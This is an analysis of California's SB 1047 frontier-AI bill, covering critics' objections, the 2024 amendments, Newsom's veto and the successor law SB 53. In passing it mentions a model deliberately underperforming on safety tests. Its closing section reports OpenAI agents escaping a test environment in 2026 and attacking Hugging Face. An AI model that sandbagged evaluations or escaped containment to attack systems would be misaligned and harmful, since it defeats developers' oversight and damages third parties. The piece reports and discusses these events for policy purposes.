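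Mowshowitz pointed out that California's perjury statute applies only to people who know their statement is false, and that prosecutions are rare. Alexander, a doctor, said that he signed medical leave forms under penalty of perjury and did not go to jail when a diagnosis was wrong. Ball had partly conceded the point in his February rebuttal, doubting that an uncertain claim about the future could be "knowingly false testimony", but he still chose to interpret the bill as written. However, the bill's standard was to "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability, not to guarantee safety.

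The March version also treated a developer that made a good-faith error as complying if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. This did not protect a developer whose determination was unreasonable, and the committee noted the tension between the two rules. A careless company realistically risked a civil lawsuit by the Attorney General, but the fear of prison persisted. Chamber of Progress later warned on its campaign page that perjury carries up to four years in prison.

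### Copies on other people's computers

The bill would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of any covered model without a safety determination. If this included copies that other people had downloaded, no developer could have lawfully published such a model's weights.

The definition of a shutdown in the February text covered copies and derivatives on all machines "within custody, control, or possession of a person". Mowshowitz read this as the developer's own machines, including rented ones. He argued that the drafters would have had no reason to mention custody or control if they had meant every copy. He had complained in February that a shutdown limited to the developer's copies would fail when it was most needed.

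The wider reading had some basis in the bill's text, which referred to "a person", not "the developer", and defined a person as almost any individual or private organisation. The Judiciary Committee also described the requirement as a "kill switch" for all copies "on all computers and storage devices", without mentioning custody. ITIF's summary omitted the custody limit too. Alexander found the definition "a little ambiguous" and reported that Wiener's office had confirmed the narrower meaning to Asterisk.

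The narrower reading fits the bill's wording better, though a court would not have had to follow an assurance given to a magazine. Under that reading, open-weight developers would not have had to shut down other people's copies of their models, but they would still have needed reasonable safeguards against misuse before release.

### State or federal rules

ITIF wanted national standards that would prevent states from writing their own. It said Wiener was wrong to think federal action unlikely, because the Commerce Department had already created an AI Safety Institute and NIST was gathering advice on safety standards. A separate California law could lead other states to pass conflicting rules and encourage companies to leave the state.

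The business coalition also warned of a "patchwork" of state laws and asked California to let the institute finish its work first. It called the bill "more far-reaching than anything seen to date", partly because, it said, the bill covered fine-tuning by customers. The coalition misread the bill on this point, since the safety process did not apply to people who modified someone else's model.

Wiener answered at the 23 April hearing that Congress had failed for years to pass laws on social media and data privacy, and that an executive order "can be revoked in a heartbeat". ITIF's evidence of federal progress was work done under such an order, which President Trump later revoked. The bill also drew on that work by referring to NIST guidance. The objection to having fifty different state laws was harder to answer.

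### Imagined threats and real incumbents

Chamber of Progress objected to the bill's purpose as well as its wording. It told the Judiciary Committee that SB 1047 forced developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok". The committee replied that this contradicted public warnings from industry leaders and from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Those warnings show that the concern was respectable, but they don't prove it was correct. Wiener made a more modest case to the committee. He said tests suggested that current models did not yet have hazardous capabilities, but showed warning signs that much larger ones might.

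The group also argued that the bill would protect the largest companies. Because derivative models escaped most of the duties, it said, developers would build on big firms' models instead of training their own, and fewer new competitors would appear. The bill did treat derivative models more leniently, but a derivative of a small company's model received the same relief as a derivative of Google's. A newcomer whose model scored below one already found safe could also use the shortcut to a safety determination, so the burden would have fallen mainly on newcomers trying to overtake the leaders.

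Mowshowitz and Alexander could only guess how heavy that burden would be, since neither had data from a company that had tried to comply. Mowshowitz accepted that the rules might help established companies somewhat, but expected compliance to cost little compared with training. Alexander guessed that safety testing would add less than 1 percent to the cost of a model that took hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

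Chamber of Progress did praise one part of the bill, the public computing cluster CalCompute. Mowshowitz, who thought the bill would do more good than harm, called CalCompute "a terrible idea".

### Calls for a stronger bill

Mowshowitz's first article both defended the bill and warned about its weak points. He worried about the benchmark shortcut because a company could deliberately hold down its scores, or an earlier developer could have inflated the scores used for comparison. A sufficiently capable model might even recognise the test and do badly on purpose. He also thought the penalties were too small, writing, "If you want to ignore this law, you probably can."

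The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 call for a six-month pause, supported the bill but asked the Judiciary Committee for several changes. It wanted the state to conduct audits itself or require independent ones, rather than leave outside audits to the companies' judgement, so that large companies would not be "grading their own homework". The committee agreed that independent audits might be critical. The institute also wanted to remove the $500 million damage minimum for cyberattacks and autonomous crimes, which it considered very high and almost impossible to assess in advance. It warned that private donations to CalCompute could give regulated companies influence over a public project.

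In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024) proposed changing the basis for liability to strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its model causes even if it was careful. Courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Weil argued that because nobody knew how to make frontier models reliably safe, a company could follow every recognised practice and still cause a disaster, and the Attorney General would struggle to prove that it should have done more. In his view, strict liability would give companies a reason to look for better precautions instead of completing a checklist.

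Weil acknowledged that strict liability has a limit, because a catastrophe could cost more than any company or insurer can pay. He therefore also wanted compulsory insurance, and punitive damages for smaller incidents that showed a model could have caused far more harm. He criticised the bill for basing its fines on training costs, which may have little to do with how dangerous a model is. Unlike Howard, he thought the danger justified some loss of open-source development. Wiener had rejected automatic liability before he filed the bill.

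### The vote in the Senate

The objections had little effect on the Senate's votes. At the hearing on 23 April, Ben Golombek of the California Chamber of Commerce was the only main witness against the bill. He said that developers would be liable even when outsiders bypassed a model's safeguards. Scott Wilk, one of the two Republicans who had not voted on 2 April, said he had abstained because much of the subject was too difficult for senators to understand. He had since read more about AI and now preferred to "err on the side of safety than innovation". The committee approved the bill 11 to 0.

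Opposition outside the Capitol grew in May, when the AI Alliance, a group founded by IBM and Meta to promote open AI development, publicly raised concerns about the bill's burden on open-source developers. The Appropriations Committee placed the bill on its suspense file on 6 May and released it ten days later by 5 votes to 0, according to FastDemocracy. The Senate passed it on 21 May by 32 votes to 1.

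## How did the February text lead to the fight that ended in a veto?

After the Senate passed SB 1047 on 21 May 2024, Wiener and the Assembly rewrote it in three main rounds, on 5 June, on 18 June and in August. They removed or narrowed most of the wording that critics had attacked in the spring but kept the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Governor Newsom's main stated reason for vetoing the bill was that it regulated models by size and cost.

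### The amendments

The dates in the table come from the 8 April, 5 June and final versions of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), and from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for its 18 June hearing. Wiener announced the main August changes on the 15th, when the Assembly Appropriations Committee released the bill.

| Provision | February wording | Objection | Change and date |
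|---|---|---|---|
| Performance test | Includes models below 10^26 operations that perform about as well | Might reach start-ups and open models as training became cheaper | 5 June: no performance test; new $100 million cost threshold alongside 10^26 operations |
| Positive safety determination | Exempts a developer that can "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability | Nobody can test a model before training it | Second half of April: new name, "limited duty exemption"; 18 June: no exemption |
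| Good-faith errors | No protection for an unreasonable determination | Developers might pay for honest mistakes | By 20 March: 30 days after training to report an error; 18 June: clause gone with the exemption |
| Perjury | Pre-training certificate under penalty of perjury | Prison for a wrong forecast | August: statement of compliance without a perjury clause |
| Full shutdown | All copies in the custody, control or possession of "a person" | Open-weight developers cannot stop other people's copies | 5 June: only machines held by the developer or a cluster operator; 18 June: only derivatives the developer controls |
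| Derivative models | No limit on later training | Endless responsibility for other people's changes | 5 June: limit of 25 percent of original compute; 18 June: 3 × 10^25 operations; August: added $10 million cost test |
| Frontier Model Division | New office in the Department of Technology | Too much power over vague standards | 18 June: Division under a five-member board; August: no Division, nine-member board |
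| Attorney General | Penalties for any violation | Punishment before any harm | August: penalties only after harm or an imminent threat |

The cost threshold addressed the complaint that the bill could apply to small developers. From 5 June, the bill covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. This left a gap, because the bill no longer covered cheaper models, even those that matched the largest ones.

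The Assembly committee recognized that models trained with 10^25 operations, the level in European Union law, might one day be dangerous, and that models trained with 10^26 might prove harmless. Its amendments let the Frontier Model Division change the compute threshold starting in 2027. The Division could not change the $100 million cost threshold, so the bill would not have covered a dangerous model that cost less until the Legislature acted.

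The safety determination was removed in stages. The 5 June text made it optional and set the standard at "reasonable assurance" that a model had no hazardous capability, specifying that this did not mean full or practical certainty. Two weeks later the committee dropped the determination. It quoted the California Chamber of Commerce's "catch-22" complaint, which the Senate Judiciary Committee had rejected in April, and agreed that asking developers to assess a model that did not exist was confusing.

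Dropping the exemption made the bill stricter in one respect, since every developer of a covered model now had to write a safety protocol and assess its model. The committee also made outside audits compulsory from 2028, and the final text brought that date forward to 2026. In return, developers could now train a model and carry out "reasonable evaluation" even if an unreasonable risk remained, though they could not otherwise use or release it.

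The 25 percent limit on derivative models was close to what Mowshowitz had proposed in the spring. The committee replaced it with a fixed number of operations but doubted that even this was workable, because a developer would be responsible for fine-tuning that used almost a third as much compute as the 10^26 threshold. Even a little fine-tuning can matter a great deal. OpenAI had told customers that 50 to 100 examples were enough to start changing a model's behaviour. The committee estimated that those examples came to 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text). Leaked figures, which the committee considered roughly right, put GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many.

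The August text added a $10 million threshold for fine-tuning, so that a company that spent less would not take on a developer's duties. But the drafters also put the threshold into the definition of a derivative. Read literally, the text treated a copy fine-tuned for less than $10 million as neither a new covered model nor a derivative. This was probably a mistake, because cheap fine-tuning is an easy way to remove safeguards, and the original developer still had to explain how its tests accounted for such changes.

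The bill made an exception for harms that people could have caused without a covered model. The committee pointed out that this might exempt a robot that stabbed people, because its maker could have stabbed them without it. Another June amendment therefore limited the exception to harms from information that was already public.

The February text let the state seek penalties for any violation, but allowed an injunction only after harm or an imminent threat. The final text required harm or an imminent threat for penalties but not for injunctions. The usual summary, that the Attorney General lost the power to sue before harm, is therefore only partly right, because the Attorney General could still ask a court to stop a company that ignored its duties. The final text also no longer required the Attorney General to sue. The maximum penalties remained 10 and 30 percent, but were now based on the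 cost of the computing power used in training.

Amendments also removed several vaguer or less central provisions, including the rules on uniform prices. Developers now had to "consider" industry best practices and official guidance instead of implementing all of it, and the legal standard became "reasonable care", a familiar one in negligence law.

### The summer campaign

The large developers, which had stayed out of the debate in the spring, now joined it. Meta and Google sent letters of objection. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill, and the start-up investor Y Combinator organised a letter from founders in June. OpenAI announced its opposition on 21 August, arguing that rules on national security risks belonged in federal law and that the bill could drive talent out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any of the bill's provisions.

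Some of the opponents' arguments were out of date. Two days after the June hearing, Y Combinator warned in a letter that a "kill switch" could amount to a ban on open-source AI. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had co-founded a start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz, made a similar argument in *Fortune* on 6 August. By then the shutdown duty no longer extended to derivatives outside the developer's control. The Assembly committee had already tried to settle the point, writing that downloaded models "will not contain an immutable kill switch". But the June text still put no such limit on the original model, and the drafters added the words "controlled by a developer" there only later.

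The warnings about prison had more basis in the text, because the perjury clause stayed in the bill until August. Y Combinator repeated the mistaken claim that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener wrote to both investment firms in early July to correct this and other claims.

Anthropic had more influence on the wording than any open opponent. In July it offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it. It wanted the state to hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused, instead of enforcing detailed safety practices in advance, and it opposed creating the Frontier Model Division. Wiener accepted some of these changes in August. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though the company was not certain. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, supported the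 bill more clearly on 26 August, but said the decision was a tough one.

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August. Sources give the vote as 48–16 or 49–15, possibly because Assembly members may add or change votes after a roll call if the result stays the same. Either count was short of the 54 votes, two-thirds of the 80-member Assembly, needed to override a veto. The Senate accepted the amendments the next day by 30 votes to 9. In May only one senator had voted against a version that was harsher in most respects, so the summer's opposition had reduced Wiener's support.

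### The veto message and Wiener's reply

In his veto message of 29 September, Newsom asked whether the state should regulate models according to their cost and computation or their actual risks. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that SB 1047 would impose strict rules on large models even for basic tasks, without considering whether people deployed a system in a high-risk setting, relied on it for critical decisions or gave it sensitive data.

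Newsom wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing, but he did not reject early regulation. In a later analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted his statement that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe".

Wiener called the veto a setback for oversight of powerful companies. He argued that it left them with voluntary commitments that nobody could enforce, while Congress remained paralysed. He also found the veto message inconsistent because it faulted the bill for doing both too little and too much, and he rejected the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis.

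Newsom's objection about smaller models was the sounder of his two, as the efficient models of 2026 have shown. His other objection favored regulating by use, which, like Howard's proposal in the spring, would do little against criminals who run a model in private.

### Scope, lobbying and politics

Newsom's stated reason for the veto was partly a criticism of the February text, which already included the 10^26 threshold. But he also criticised the cost threshold, which Wiener added in June when he removed the performance test. That test would have covered smaller models that performed as well as the large ones, although it measured general ability and could have missed a specialised model for designing viruses. Wiener made these changes to protect start-ups, but they left the bill more open to the complaint that it covered only expensive models.

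Newsom's signing of SB 53 exactly a year later is a stronger reason to doubt that scope decided the matter. SB 53 used the same compute threshold as SB 1047. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that the Legislature had narrowed SB 53 to exclude models below that threshold and had raised the revenue at which its heavier duties began from $100 million to $500 million. SB 53 therefore depended on size even more than SB 1047 did, so if size had been Newsom's decisive objection, he should have vetoed both.

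The two bills differed much more in what they required than in scope. SB 1047 would have let a court judge whether a company had taken reasonable care, and would have barred the company from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. SB 53 mostly required companies to publish their plans and follow them. This suggests that the burden on developers mattered more to Newsom than the scope did. That burden also came from the February design, though the August text worded it more gently.

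Lobbying and party politics probably mattered too. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, publicly opposed the bill in August, as did eight Democratic members of Congress from California. At a Salesforce conference less than two weeks before the veto, Newsom said he worried about a chilling effect on open-source development and about the state's competitiveness. Opponents had made the same arguments, but he gave them much less attention in his formal message. Nobody outside the governor's office can tell whether he was persuaded or wanted to avoid a fight with an important industry.

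The comparison with SB 53 has limits because circumstances had changed by 2025. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order, Anthropic endorsed the new bill, and Newsom had a report from his own experts to rely on. Newsom might also have accepted a disclosure law in 2024, but Wiener had not offered him one.

### What survived in SB 53

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced that Li, the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the computer scientist Jennifer Tour Chayes would help develop safeguards. Their group's final report, published in June 2025, recommended public disclosure of safety practices, whistleblower protections, a system for reporting incidents and more third-party assessment. It advised against relying on a single measure to decide what the rules should cover, but accepted training compute as a practical first filter. This supported Wiener's decision to keep the compute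 threshold. He amended SB 53 to follow much of the group's advice.

MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, described SB 53 as largely a transparency law. All developers above the compute threshold must publish basic reports on the models they release. Those with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they apply recognised standards, test for catastrophic risks and reduce them. A catastrophic risk involves serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage, twice SB 1047's dollar figure.

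SB 53's framework descends from the February bill's safety and security protocol. SB 53 also kept incident reports, whistleblower protections and plans for CalCompute. It has no full shutdown requirement, no ban on releasing dangerous models and no duty on cloud companies to check their customers. It caps penalties at $1 million per violation, while SB 1047 would have allowed at least $10 million for a first violation involving a covered model if there was harm or an imminent threat.

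An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but the Legislature dropped them to satisfy opponents. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025), the analyst Jessica Ji said the companies were "basically already doing these things". That made SB 53 easier to pass but limited how much it could change their behaviour. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier AI laws, and all three states' laws are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

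### The Hugging Face attack and the 2026 lawsuit

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SB 53 did not cover the attack, and Wiener called that a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

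SB 1047 might not have prevented the attack either. The agents escaped during an evaluation, and the final text banned the use of dangerous models but made an exception for reasonable evaluation. The bill's general duty of care covered mass casualties, $500 million in damage and comparable harms, all far worse than anything reported in this case. The annual audits might have helped more, because an outside auditor would have examined OpenAI's safeguards and internal controls before the attack.

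California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under older and broader laws than SB 53. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes, not SB 53. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and misled the public about its safeguards. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants court orders, the surrender of profits and $2,500 for each proven violation of the unfair competition law by each defendant. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI said the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory had identified.

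Wiener won Pelosi's seat in Congress that month. He said "We need to slow this down" and supported a strong federal regulator, compulsory testing and audits, and a mandatory kill switch, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026). In December he urged the new Congress to take "very strong action" on AI, Lotz (2026) reported in *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*. His federal programme is closer to the bill he filed in February 2024 than to the law Newsom signed.
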